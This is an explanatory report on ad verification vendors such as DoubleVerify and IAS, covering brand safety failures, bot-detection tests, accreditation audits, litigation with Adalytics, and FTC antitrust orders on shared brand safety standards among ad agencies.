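In early 2025, Adalytics was studying how US government ads reached bots when it happened on an archived page where a major advertiser's ads had run beside what looked like an explicit image of a young child. It stopped looking at the archive and reported the page to the FBI and child protection bodies. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Marketing Brew (*Legislators ask DoubleVerify, IAS for answers after new report*, 2025) that it had sent takedown notices for two items it judged to be child sexual abuse material.

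The page belonged to imgbb.com, a free service for uploading pictures anonymously. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website*, published that February, notes that America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children notified the site about such material dozens of times between 2021 and 2023. Adalytics found ads there for Mastercard, Starbucks, the Department of Homeland Security and the charity Save the Children. Several advertisers said their brand safety vendors had marked 100% of their measured ads on the site as safe or suitable. Adalytics doubted this, and independent crawl data confirmed that some of the same advertisers' ads had run beside explicit sexual content.

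On the day the study came out, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to DoubleVerify, IAS, Google, Amazon and two industry bodies that certify such vendors, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. They asked DoubleVerify how much it had earned from measuring ads on sites known to host abuse material, and whether it checked the national centre's published list each year (U.S. Senate, 2025, letter to DoubleVerify). They told IAS it was "inexcusable" to withhold from customers the addresses of the pages where their ads had run (U.S. Senate, 2025, letter to IAS).

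DoubleVerify replied publicly that the site accounted for 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days, and that most of these had appeared beside neutral content. It said it had also blocked tens of thousands of ads there. It added that pages with enough traffic had received the right labels, including "Adult & Sexual", and that the study did not show its clients' ads beside child abuse images.

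DoubleVerify measures so many ads that even this small percentage comes to roughly 350,000 a month. At seven cents per thousand, DoubleVerify earned about $25 from them. That gave it no financial reason to protect the site and almost none to look at it closely. This is a different problem from capture, because DoubleVerify didn't need to be pressured into overlooking these pages. Checking them would have cost more than they brought in.

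Low traffic is a reasonable excuse for missing a single page, but a poor one for missing the whole site, which was on a public list that one employee could have read in an afternoon. DoubleVerify also did not explain in its statement whether its reports counted unclassified pages as safe. If they did, a customer could have received a score of 100% for a site that DoubleVerify had barely examined.

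In response to the publicity, DoubleVerify blocked the site for its customers, began reviewing similar sites and promised a separate category for file-sharing services. It also planned to start reporting the addresses of individual pages, according to Campaign Asia's *DoubleVerify to add URL-level reporting amid CASM controversy*. This may be the most useful change, because a customer with the addresses can open a hundred pages at random and compare them with the vendor's ratings, without waiting for another Adalytics study.

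### Platforms that outsiders cannot inspect

Adalytics could do this work only because open websites send their code to anyone who visits. AdExchanger observed that Reddit carries far more unsuitable material than Fandom, but Reddit does not allow outside vendors' code on its pages, so Adalytics had nothing to examine. On other closed platforms, vendors also have to work mainly with the posts, videos and placement records that the platform supplies. They may not know if the platform leaves something out.

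DoubleVerify and IAS have nevertheless competed to sign agreements with Meta, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit and Amazon. Ad buyers told AdExchanger that the resulting reports showed placements to be 100% safe. Nearly all of them may have been safe, since most posts are harmless and platforms have their own reasons for keeping ads away from the worst ones.

But a high safety score can also come from a bad detector. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 ads and 100 of them appear beside unsuitable posts, so the true score is 99%. A vendor that catches 90 of the 100 and raises no false alarms will report 99.1%. A vendor that catches only 10 will report 99.9%, and one that catches none will report 100%. The vendor that misses the most therefore reports the score most welcome to the advertiser's marketing department and to the platform, which decides whether to keep giving the vendor data.

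An advertiser could compare these vendors by placing ads beside posts it knows are unsuitable and counting how many each vendor reports. On a closed platform, the advertiser would probably need the platform's help. Without such a test, the absence of scandals on closed platforms is weak evidence that ratings there are better.

The same problem now arises with ads in AI chatbots. In October 2026 IAS began rating ads inside ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers. These ads appear below the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI says it keeps users' conversations private from advertisers. IAS did not specify whether it receives placement data from OpenAI, runs its own code or samples conversations (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*). Advertisers need to know this to judge how independent the ratings are.

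### News pages that lose advertising

A vendor can also be too strict. The crudest tool is the keyword list, which keeps ads off any page containing a chosen word. An advertiser that blocks "shot" to avoid stories about murders will also block stories about vaccines, basketball and photography. More advanced systems are designed to account for context, but IAS's ratings for the space capsule and the lattes suggest that they can still make mistakes.

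A newspaper can lose advertising even when its pages are rated accurately. DoubleVerify lets advertisers avoid categories including crime, politics, disasters and "sensitive breaking news", and an advertiser that avoids all four has deliberately excluded much of a newspaper's front page. The newspaper may then lose a bidder for its most important reporting. Adalytics recorded the ratings of news pages but not how much money publishers lost because of them. A medium rating may cost a newspaper nothing if the advertiser blocks only high-risk pages.

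Vendors have an incentive to be strict on well-known news sites. If a vendor lets an ad run beside a story about a massacre, the advertiser may find a screenshot of it in the trade press. If the vendor wrongly rejects a harmless article, the advertiser buys a similar slot elsewhere and probably never notices. The newspaper, which did not order the rating, bears the loss. DoubleVerify said in 2024 that no customer had expressed concerns about the accuracy of its categories, but AdExchanger reported that many publishers complain about their accuracy.

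These incentives might also explain why newspapers were rated riskier than racist fan pages. Vendors have reason to examine popular pages and rate them cautiously, and little reason to examine obscure ones. IAS may have returned "very low" for pages it had never examined, but it has not explained the ratings. Some brands in the study said they paid for keyword blocking, and their ads still ran on obscure pages with the forbidden words in the address.

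### The customers mostly stayed

In 2024, a marketer at a Fortune 500 company told Adalytics that the company would stop buying through any vendor that let its ads run on the lynching page, and an unnamed source told Digiday that "brand safety is a joke". By that October, the Justice Department and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had asked advertisers about both vendors, according to Marketing Brew.

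DoubleVerify's financial reports show little sign of a boycott. Each year from 2022 to 2025, it kept customers who had provided more than 95% of the previous year's advertiser revenue. In 2025, the first full year after the Fandom study and the year of the imgbb study, it kept 99% of its 75 largest customers and increased its revenue by 14%. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 110 to 131.

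Annual growth in spending by DoubleVerify's existing customers did slow, from 24% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. The studies may have contributed, but most of the slowdown came in 2024, and the Fandom study appeared only in August of that year. A growing company's older customers also tend to run out of new things to buy from it. DoubleVerify might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but the publicity clearly did not drive many customers away.

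Advertisers had several reasons to stay with DoubleVerify. The obvious alternative, IAS, looked worse in the Fandom study. Without page addresses, most customers could not tell whether the failures had affected them much. And some may have been buying protection from blame as much as accuracy. A marketing director whose ad appears beside something dreadful can say the company paid for a well-known safety service, even if that service's ratings are mediocre.

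In the earlier formula, Adalytics raised q, the chance of exposure, but L, the loss on exposure, turned out to be small, so their product, the deterrent, was weak. The new reporting of page addresses suggests that outside investigators can improve a market like this, but they will have more effect if customers can also see which competitor is better or claim compensation.

Price is putting more visible pressure on the vendors. Rijo (2026), in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*, reports that DoubleVerify's revenue rose 9% in the third quarter of 2026, to $205.6 million. Its advertisers had it measure 11% more ads but paid 2% less per thousand, and over the first nine months of the year the fee fell 4%. A competitor, FouAnalytics, has begun offering unlimited verification for $2 million a year, which would pay for measuring about 29 billion ads at DoubleVerify's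 average price. A flat fee removes the reward for measuring more ads, but it also means that each extra page the vendor examines adds to its costs without adding revenue.

Both large vendors have also changed hands. Novacap, a Canadian private equity firm, completed its purchase of IAS in December 2025 in a deal valued at about $1.9 billion (Integral Ad Science, *IAS Announces Completion of Acquisition by Novacap*, 2025). Axios (2025) linked the sale to generative AI, which had reduced web traffic and left IAS with less to measure. Nielsen, best known for its television audience figures, agreed in August 2026 to buy DoubleVerify at 30% above its share price (Bastidas, *Nielsen to Acquire DoubleVerify for Over $2 Billion*, 2026). It completed the $2.15 billion purchase on 30 November (Manfredi, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*, 2026).

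afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify will keep its name and operate independently of Nielsen's other businesses. It will need to show that this separation is real, because Nielsen also serves the platforms and content creators that sell ad space. Outsiders will have less to go on when they judge it. Neither vendor is a listed company any more, and DoubleVerify will stop publishing the accounts that showed how many customers it kept after the two studies.

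## Bot detection in advertising and the accreditation of its vendors

DoubleVerify and IAS also sell bot detection, which ought to be easier to judge than brand safety because whether a visitor is a person is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether a page is offensive.

In the simplest kind of ad fraud, someone sets up a website or app, sends bots to it and collects the money that advertisers pay to appear there. DoubleVerify (2025) describes a network of fraudulent white-noise apps, some of them designed for young children, that each took at least $225,000 a month from advertisers. Many other bots are harmless, such as those that search engines use to index pages, but ads may load when they visit too. Advertisers don't want to pay for either kind of traffic, so the industry uses a broader term, invalid traffic, for all ad views and clicks that don't come from real people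 with genuine interest.

The industry's two classes of invalid traffic come from the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). The Council is an American non-profit that accredits companies that measure audiences.

General invalid traffic is the kind that a vendor can catch with lists and routine checks. Every browser sends a website a line of text, called a user agent, that names the browser and the device. Bots that don't disguise themselves put their own names there, and the IAB Tech Lab, a trade body, keeps a list of these names. Another industry body, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), lists the internet addresses of data centres, since few people browse from them.

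Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to find. A bot may be disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser or run on a hijacked home computer. The vendor has to combine many weaker signals and may need people to investigate.

As with brand safety, a vendor can act before the auction or after the ad has loaded. In pre-bid filtering, it gives the ad-buying platform a list of suspicious addresses and devices to avoid. After delivery, it can exclude ads shown to bots from the number the advertiser should pay for.

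### What accreditation covers

Independent accountants such as EY audit each accredited product every year. The Council designs the audits, and its members, who include media companies, advertisers and ad agencies, review the results. The vendor pays for the audits. Fees can reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, according to Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, the March 2025 report that started a public argument about the value of these audits.

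The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), a reply to Adalytics, says that the auditors inspect code, test the vendor's controls and run test activity through its live systems. Among other things, they check that the vendor applies the lists of known bots and data centres to every ad view after delivery. The Council doesn't require pre-bid filtering and advises caution about it, because a criminal who notices that ads have stopped loading can work out how the bot was detected.

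Vendors can also ask for accreditation of their pre-bid products. The auditors then check that the vendor's lists are accurate and available, but they don't check what the buying platforms do with the lists or examine anyone's bills. A vendor can earn accreditation for sophisticated traffic without catching all of it, and the Council thinks it "very likely" that a material amount goes undetected.

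Companies that hold TAG's Certified Against Fraud seal must filter all the ad transactions they handle for both classes of invalid traffic, before or after the auction, in line with a recognised standard. When Adalytics' report appeared, TAG's chief executive defended the vendors by pointing to their audits under the Council's scheme. The seal therefore seems to add little independent evidence that these vendors are accurate.

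The limits of these audits matter because so many companies handle each ad. HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, supplies pre-bid checks to many of the platforms and exchanges that buy and sell ads, including Google and The Trade Desk. When The Trade Desk announced its partnership in 2017, its chief executive promised to "block non-human impressions at the front door". HUMAN tells the platform whether a visitor looks like a bot, but the platform decides whether to bid. An advertiser could therefore use accredited vendors at every stage and still have its ads shown to bots that one of them had correctly identified.

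### Bots with known answers

Anyone who studies bot detection has to know which visitors really are bots. Adalytics knew this because it collected records from the operators of three bots. Every visit in these records came from a bot, so any tool that labelled one as human was wrong. The study was therefore a known-answer test, conducted without the vendors' knowledge.

The easiest bot to spot belongs to HTTP Archive, a non-profit project that visits millions of web pages each month to study how people build websites. The bot runs from Google's data centres and includes the code "PTST" in its user agent, which has been on the IAB Tech Lab's list since 2013. The bot from URLScan, a security service that opens suspicious pages for its users, is harder to spot because it usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third bot belongs to a company that Adalytics did not name. It visits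 about seven million websites a month, also presenting itself as an ordinary browser, and sometimes connects through home internet connections.

IAS's publisher tool, which had exposed its page ratings in the brand safety study, also exposed whether it labelled visitors as human or as bots. Adalytics found that the tool labelled HTTP Archive's bot as human in 16% or 17% of cases (the report gives both figures), and URLScan's bot in 77%. On The Washington Post's website, it labelled HTTP Archive's bot as human in 22 of the 32 months from January 2022 to August 2024.

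IAS's tool sometimes classified the same visitor as both a bot and a human during a single visit. When URLScan opened a Swiss news page in 2022, the page sent IAS 57 requests for a verdict. IAS's server returned "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

In the one earlier test Adalytics knew of, the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website in 2016, filled it with stolen content, installed several vendors' code and paid a supplier to send bots. IAS labelled 83% of the bots as human. The supplier told Dhar that IAS had been lucky to catch even 17%, and that it usually caught about 5%.

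There is less evidence on DoubleVerify, whose labels are hidden. AdExchanger's *Adalytics: The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* describes an internal analysis shared by a publisher who pays DoubleVerify hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. In that analysis, DoubleVerify's publisher tool had labelled 21% of URLScan's visits to the publisher's sites as human.

| Tester | Bot | Tool | Bots labelled human |
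|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar, 2016 | Bought from a supplier of fake traffic | IAS | 83% |
| Adalytics, visits in 2022–2024 | HTTP Archive (gives its name) | IAS publisher tool | 16% or 17% |
| Adalytics, visits in 2019–2024 | URLScan (usually disguised) | IAS publisher tool | 77% |
| Anonymous publisher | URLScan (usually disguised) | DoubleVerify publisher tool | 21% |

Adalytics also found ads that had reached bots even though the advertiser seemed to have paid to avoid them. A US Navy recruiting ad that URLScan's bot received on msn.com contained an apparent billing reference to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. On Tripadvisor, IAS's tool correctly labelled a visitor as a bot, but an Air New Zealand ad loaded anyway, and it contained a reference to a charge for IAS's own fraud filter. Either the companies that placed the ad didn't receive the label or they ignored it.

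### What the test could not measure

The 17% figure is hard to excuse, since a tool only had to look for a name on a public list. The 77% is harder to interpret. URLScan visits pages that its users submit, often because the pages look suspicious, so its visits are not a random sample of web traffic. Its bot also isn't trying to earn money from ads. Criminals have more reason to hide their bots, so vendors might miss even more of those, but vendors also have more reason to look for them.

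The test included no people, so it measured how often IAS's tool missed a bot but not how often it labelled a person as one. A tool that labelled every visitor a bot would have got a perfect score, even though it would be useless to publishers. A fuller test would mix bots with visitors known to be human.

As in the brand safety study, the results cover only IAS's publisher tool, and its products for advertisers may have done better. Advertisers also don't necessarily pay for ads that reach bots. Google told AdExchanger that it sometimes lets an ad load for a suspected bot to avoid alerting the operator or to collect more evidence, and removes the charge later.

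Adalytics acknowledged much of this. It warned readers not to draw conclusions about scale or blame, and noted that a platform might have overruled a vendor's correct verdict. But its summary said that log files and invoices from some large advertisers "suggested" that ad companies had billed them for ads shown to declared bots. Those records were private, so readers could not check the report's most serious claim.

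### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify's main defence was that it catches bots after delivery, as the Council's standard requires, and leaves them out of the count of billable ads. It reviewed the 115 examples in the report that it took to be about its work. It found no sign of its own code in 62 of them and had already deleted the data for another 10. It matched the remaining 43 to its records and found that it had marked every one as a bot after delivery.

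DoubleVerify raised other good objections. More than 90% of Adalytics's examples came from URLScan, whose chief executive told DoubleVerify that having the scanner announce itself would "defeat the purpose of the tool". So most of the examples did not involve declared bots, although Adalytics called its study the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in advertising. The billing references in the ads were a buying platform's code, not DoubleVerify's, and in at least one case the advertiser had not switched on the filter that the code mentioned.

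These objections seriously weaken the suggestion that DoubleVerify's customers routinely pay for obvious bots. Adalytics later argued in court that the report "never states or implies" that customers were billed for specific ads. But DoubleVerify was checking its own records, and no outsider has published a check of the 43 matches. DoubleVerify's count also saves an advertiser money only if the company billing the advertiser accepts it. One buyer told AdExchanger that they weren't sure how accurate these refunds were.

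The reply is a weaker defense of pre-bid filtering, for which some advertisers pay millions of dollars a year. DoubleVerify said that in the examples from 2024, the filter was off or could not work, sometimes because the ads were part of a test. It acknowledged that some buying platforms don't let it filter by user agent, the label that identifies an undisguised bot. It said it could still catch more than 99% of general invalid traffic on one such platform by using other signals. By its figures, switching on the filter cuts known bots from under 1% of ads bought through automated auctions to under 0.03%. If those figures are right, the filter works well on known bots, but most advertisers had few of them even without it.

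The ads shown to HTTP Archive's bot were also avoidable. The Council noted that platforms and publishers could use the public lists of known bots and data centres to block their traffic with "minimal risk". The Arena Group, a publisher, told AdExchanger that it uses the public bot list and an outside vendor to withhold ads from about 40% of the traffic to its sites.

DoubleVerify's reply does not help Integral Ad Science (IAS) either. IAS called claims in the report "unsubstantiated and misleading", but its tool mislabeled HTTP Archive's bot, which was an error whether or not an advertiser paid for an ad.

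### Charging for every ad

In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, a former IAS employee claimed to have seen IAS run its bot detection code on only 50% of traffic, which is one possible explanation for the errors. A media executive at one brand objected that buyers assume the checks happen every time, "because I pay a CPM on 100% of the impressions" (a CPM is a price per thousand ads).

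Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate how common bots are. If bots account for 1% of a campaign's million ad views, a check of 10,000 views will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. But a vendor that sells a filter has to check every visitor, because it can't block a bot it hasn't examined.

Adalytics' results don't fit the employee's account very well. If IAS's publisher tool had skipped half of all visitors and called them human by default, it would have mislabelled at least half of HTTP Archive's visits, but it mislabelled only about a sixth. Perhaps the tool compared every user agent with the list and ran its more intensive checks on a sample. That would fit the 77% figure for URLScan, but so would checking everyone with a weak detector. A bot detection expert told AdExchanger that sampling could not explain the inconsistent results and called them "a detection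 failure".

The Council stated that none of the invalid traffic services it accredits use sampling. This doesn't prove the former employee wrong, because the Council had never accredited IAS's publisher tool.

The way vendors charge for pre-bid filtering also gives them little to gain from catching one more bot. According to an industry guide that Adalytics reproduces, the advertiser pays the fee only on auctions it wins. A vendor therefore earns nothing on an ad when its filter correctly rejects a bot, but earns its fee if the filter misses the bot and the advertiser wins the auction. The effect is probably small, since the advertiser will usually spend the money on another ad and pay the fee there. Refunds don't fully compensate the advertiser either. Jay Friedman, the head of the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that an advertiser might get the vendor's fee back but still lose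 what it had spent on the ad space and data.

### Why the auditors had not found it

In its April 2025 reply, the Council complained that Adalytics had misunderstood its standard and had never asked about it. The Council also disclosed which products its auditors had not accredited, including IAS's pre-bid filter, the publisher tool whose labels Adalytics had read, and DoubleVerify's publisher tool. An advertiser who saw that IAS was "accredited" could easily have missed that the accreditation covered only some of its products.

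The auditors checked whether a vendor applied the right lists to its own counts after delivery, whereas Adalytics checked whether bots had received ads. Whether a bot receives an ad depends on several companies, some of them outside the audit, so a vendor could pass honestly while its customers' ads kept reaching bots.

Adalytics needed no permission for its test because HTTP Archive and URLScan publish their records. A competitor, a large advertiser or the Council itself could have run much the same test years earlier. Advertisers would have needed technical staff, and a former media buyer told AdExchanger that agencies had lost too many such employees to monitor these purchases. The vendors had no reason to pay for a test that might embarrass them.

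But the auditors, unlike Adalytics, could see the vendors' internal records and could have determined whether the vendors had caught these particular bots after delivery. The Council had not tested each example when it replied. It thought the vendors probably had the answers and encouraged them to share these with clients and perhaps the public. It also planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its own testing.

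In July 2026 the Media Rating Council granted IAS's pre-bid service its first accreditation, which includes avoiding invalid traffic. This closed one of the gaps, though perhaps not because of Adalytics, since the Council had already said in its reply that IAS would submit the product for audit in 2025. Advertisers still can't tell from the accreditation whether a platform will act on IAS's advice.

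The government did less. On the day the report came out, Senator Mark Warner asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, to investigate the vendors. His questions for the FTC included whether the vendors' technology could stop ads from reaching declared bots (Sen. Warner's office, 2025). Warner had already written to the FTC about ad fraud in 2016 and 2018. No public FTC case on bot detection appears to have followed. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* explains that the agency's 2025 investigation of the advertising industry was instead about alleged boycotts of news outlets and platforms.

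### What Adalytics risked and earned

Adalytics had no contract with the vendors, so they could not punish it by cancelling one. DoubleVerify sued it in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. Adalytics called the suit a "textbook effort by a large corporation" to shut down protected criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

In April 2026 Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, let most of the case go ahead. He dismissed only the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, which DoubleVerify may bring again. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* notes that Chuang had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's allegations were true. He did not decide whether the report was misleading.

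Adalytics' business interests helped keep attention on the case. Chuang thought the report read more like an analysis than an advertisement, but Adalytics sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's, and its website had stated that it publishes research partly to "attract new clientele". An alarming report brings it more attention than a reassuring one, so its incentive is the opposite of a captured auditor's. The Wall Street Journal covered the findings, and a senator acted on them.

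The report's long list of caveats gave Adalytics little protection, because Chuang found that none specifically disclaimed the implication at issue, that DoubleVerify's service was ineffective and left customers paying for bots. DoubleVerify also alleged that Adalytics had sent drafts to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Chuang counted this in DoubleVerify's favour, although the allegations about Adalytics' intent were not "overly compelling", as Tushnet reports in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). An outside tester could reduce the risk of a similar claim with little effort by showing the vendor its findings first and stating plainly whether it knows who paid for the ads.

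DoubleVerify has also been sued, but by its shareholders, who filed a class action in May 2025, the same month DoubleVerify sued Adalytics. A later suit, brought on the company's behalf, accuses it of overbilling customers for declared bots, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*. That suit relies partly on Adalytics and The Wall Street Journal, so it is not independent evidence of overbilling.

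## Antitrust orders against shared brand safety standards

The Media Rating Council's standard gave advertisers a common definition of invalid traffic. Brand safety had no common standard until the largest advertising agencies began writing one in 2018. Agencies buy ad space for their clients and help decide which websites to avoid. Six agency groups (WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Havas, Omnicom and Interpublic, known as IPG) handled about $81 billion of American ad spending in 2023, or 52% of the total, according to the FTC's *Dentsu Complaint* (2026). The FTC also enforces competition law. Its complaint is the most detailed account of how the agencies built their standard, but the FTC chose which emails to quote.

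In April 2018 the six groups formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau inside their trade association. That September the bureau published a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content "not appropriate for any advertising support", in categories such as piracy and spam. A second document graded milder content in the same categories as low, medium or high risk, and each advertiser could decide how much risk to accept.

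The agencies had no way to make platforms apply these categories. One WPP executive compared the bureau to "a police force, but with no laws to apply". The agencies therefore joined the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for companies that buy ads, had set up GARM in June 2019. GARM published its own version of the floor in September 2020 and planned for outside vendors to apply the categories more consistently.

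### Why buyers wanted one definition

Without a shared definition of unsafe content, an advertiser cannot compare two vendors' safety scores. Suppose 1,000 ads run, 20 of them beside war reporting and 10 beside pornography. Vendor A counts both as unsafe, catches all 30 and reports that 97% of the ads were safe. Vendor B considers war reporting acceptable, misses half of the pornography and reports 99.5%. Vendor B's score is higher even though it is worse at detection, partly because it defines unsafe content more narrowly.

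Even if both vendors agree that war reporting is acceptable, the one that misses more bad pages reports a better score. If ten of 1,000 pages are bad, vendor A, which finds all ten, reports that 99% are safe, while vendor B, which finds five, reports 99.5%. But a shared definition lets the advertiser run a known-answer test, in which both vendors check the same pages with agreed labels and the advertiser sees how many of the bad ones each finds.

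Labels are harder to agree on for news than for pornography. From the start, the floor had a category for irresponsible or demeaning treatment of "debated sensitive social issues". Proposed changes that circulated in 2020 named abortion, gun control and immigration among the topics. The agencies also discussed a misinformation category that year, but put it off as "complicated and important". GARM added the category in June 2022.

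The FTC alleges that GARM's leader widened the definition of misinformation to cut off the conservative website Breitbart. The email the FTC quotes is less conclusive. In that email, the leader told a WPP executive that Breitbart's selective use of facts "was an example given" of why the definition needed changing. This could describe a plan to punish Breitbart or an ordinary argument about the definition in which someone cited a familiar example. Either way, a change in GARM's wording could affect where six agencies spent their clients' money.

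### GARM's closure and X's lawsuit

The House Judiciary Committee began investigating GARM in 2023. In July 2024 its staff published an interim report, *GARM's Harm*, which called GARM's "collusive conduct to demonetize disfavored content" alarming and probably illegal. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies on 6 August. GARM closed three days later, before any court had ruled on its conduct. WPP told business partners the following week that it would keep following GARM's standards.

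X accused companies including Mars, CVS Health and Colgate-Palmolive of using GARM to organise an illegal boycott, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). The defendants replied that X had not plausibly shown any agreement between them and also invoked the First Amendment, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year End Update* (2026).

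Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026. A company that sues under American antitrust law has to show that its loss came from reduced competition, since companies also lose customers when competition is working well. Boyle found that X had not shown this kind of injury, even if its revenue had fallen or it had cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026).

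X appealed and has some serious support. The non-profit American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* takes neither side on whether the case should continue, but argues that Boyle confused whether the alleged boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses are the kind such a boycott would cause. The institute thinks they are. The law professor John Yun argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (2026) that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, the harm falls directly on the company they bargain with. The Justice Department has also backed X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

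In July 2026 X settled with the World Federation of Advertisers. Both said the agreement "resets the relationship", according to TechSpot's *X settles with advertising group after accusing it of coordinating a boycott* (2026). X is still pursuing ten advertisers. In November several of them urged the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk bought the company (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

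### The FTC's theory of lost competition

The FTC first acted against the agencies in September 2025, when it attached brand safety conditions to its approval of Omnicom's purchase of IPG. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, along with settlements that all three had already accepted. Havas, the last of the six, faced a similar complaint on 30 June, and the FTC has since announced that the court approved that settlement too.

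X complained of lost sales, whereas the FTC's main argument is that the agencies harmed their own clients. When an agency avoids more websites, it has fewer places to put a client's ads, so the campaign reaches fewer people or costs more. Competing agencies should therefore balance safety against reach and price differently. One might sell a strict filter to a cautious bank, while another offers a discount retailer cheap ads on contentious opinion sites. If every large agency follows the same minimum standard, none has to worry that a rival will win the retailer with a looser one. Each also saves the expense of developing its own. In the FTC's account, advertisers missed out on better and cheaper tools, and conservative publishers lost advertising.

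Some evidence suggests that the agencies would otherwise have competed. In 2019, Publicis executives planned a brand safety guide because WPP had published one, and wanted theirs to contain "a lot more action". But an official of the agencies' trade association said publicly that on safety they "have to put competition aside".

The most damaging emails concern which publishers to refuse, which is a different matter from agreeing on what "misinformation" means. In 2019 a Publicis executive drafted a plan for the agencies to alert one another to content "to avoid and blacklist". In early 2022 IPG told its rivals that it was avoiding any news site that failed the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that scores news outlets for reliability. WPP and Publicis then described their own plans. Competitors who share such information can end up boycotting the same publishers without signing an agreement.

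The theory also has weak points. The advertisers, supposedly the victims, had set up GARM through their own trade body. A shared minimum standard could have increased competition between vendors such as DoubleVerify and IAS by making their work easier to compare. The FTC alleges "dramatic declines" in ad sales at conservative publishers but gives no figures and no comparison with other news sites.

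These cases settled without any court weighing the alleged collusion or making findings of fact about it, and WPP neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The "Findings" section of the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), the WPP order, covers only jurisdiction and procedure. A company may settle because it is guilty, because a trial would cost more than the settlement, or because it doesn't want a long fight with its regulator.

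### What WPP may and may not do

The order applies to WPP's American ad buying and lasts ten years.

| Subject | What WPP may not do | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rival agencies | Agree with them to limit business with a publisher over its news or its political or social commentary | Discuss a client's spending with that client |
| Lists and ratings | Choose where ads run using political viewpoint, judgements about "misinformation", outside journalistic standards or commitment to diversity | Use any of these at a client's express direction; screen out fraudulent content |
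| A client's own list | Offer a list based on those grounds to another client | Apply it for the client who asked for it |

In its press release, the FTC described the orders as preventing agreements on "common brand safety standards", but the ban on agreements between agencies covers only news and political or social commentary. WPP and Publicis could apparently still agree never to buy ads on sites that carry pornography or pirated films.

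The ban on lists is much broader than the alleged offence because it applies even when WPP acts alone. The FTC complained that the agencies had stopped offering clients different safety standards, yet the ban prevents WPP from offering its own standard for judging which news outlets are reliable. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) contains the same restriction, and the FTC has told a court that the Omnicom conditions are materially identical. Government orders have therefore given the largest agencies a common policy on contested news again.

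The FTC could defend this as a way to stop the agreement from re-forming. If all the agencies bought the same outside ratings, they could end up avoiding the same publishers without speaking to one another. Advertisers can also still tell WPP to avoid Breitbart or to use NewsGuard, but they have to make the request themselves. WPP may discuss spending with its clients, but the order doesn't make clear how far WPP can go in recommending a reliability list to a client that hasn't requested one.

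Clients' choices will also be partly visible to the government. For five years, WPP must send the FTC an annual compliance report showing how often each publisher appears on lists that clients requested on grounds of political ideology. The order doesn't require clients' names, but some companies may still prefer not to add to totals that the FTC will read.

### A monitor on WPP's payroll

The WPP order also creates an unusual kind of monitor. WPP proposes a candidate, and the FTC's staff must consent. If they can't agree within three months, the FTC proposes someone instead. The monitor becomes a salaried WPP employee for five years, with full access to staff, information and facilities. The monitor takes complaints from outsiders, reports to WPP's chief executive, can bypass the chief executive and go to the board, and writes to the FTC once a year.

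WPP needs the consent of the FTC's staff to dismiss the monitor, except for serious misconduct, such as leaking confidential information to anyone other than the FTC. In the formula from the first section, this lowers r, the added chance that a checker loses its client after an unfavourable report, though the company under examination still pays. For a monitor whose job is protected for five years, r should be close to zero until the term nears its end.

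The monitor is still under some pressure. A monitor who wants another job at WPP afterwards has a reason to be agreeable, and WPP and the monitor may negotiate another form of pay instead of the salary. The order gives an example of serious misconduct but does not specify who decides whether it has occurred.

The monitor also depends on the FTC, because its staff approve the appointment and its chairman can abolish the post at any time. A monitor who wants to please a chairman with strong views about media bias might interpret "political or ideological viewpoints" very broadly. WPP's first compliance report isn't due until April 2027, so it is too early to know how well the arrangement works.

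### NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC

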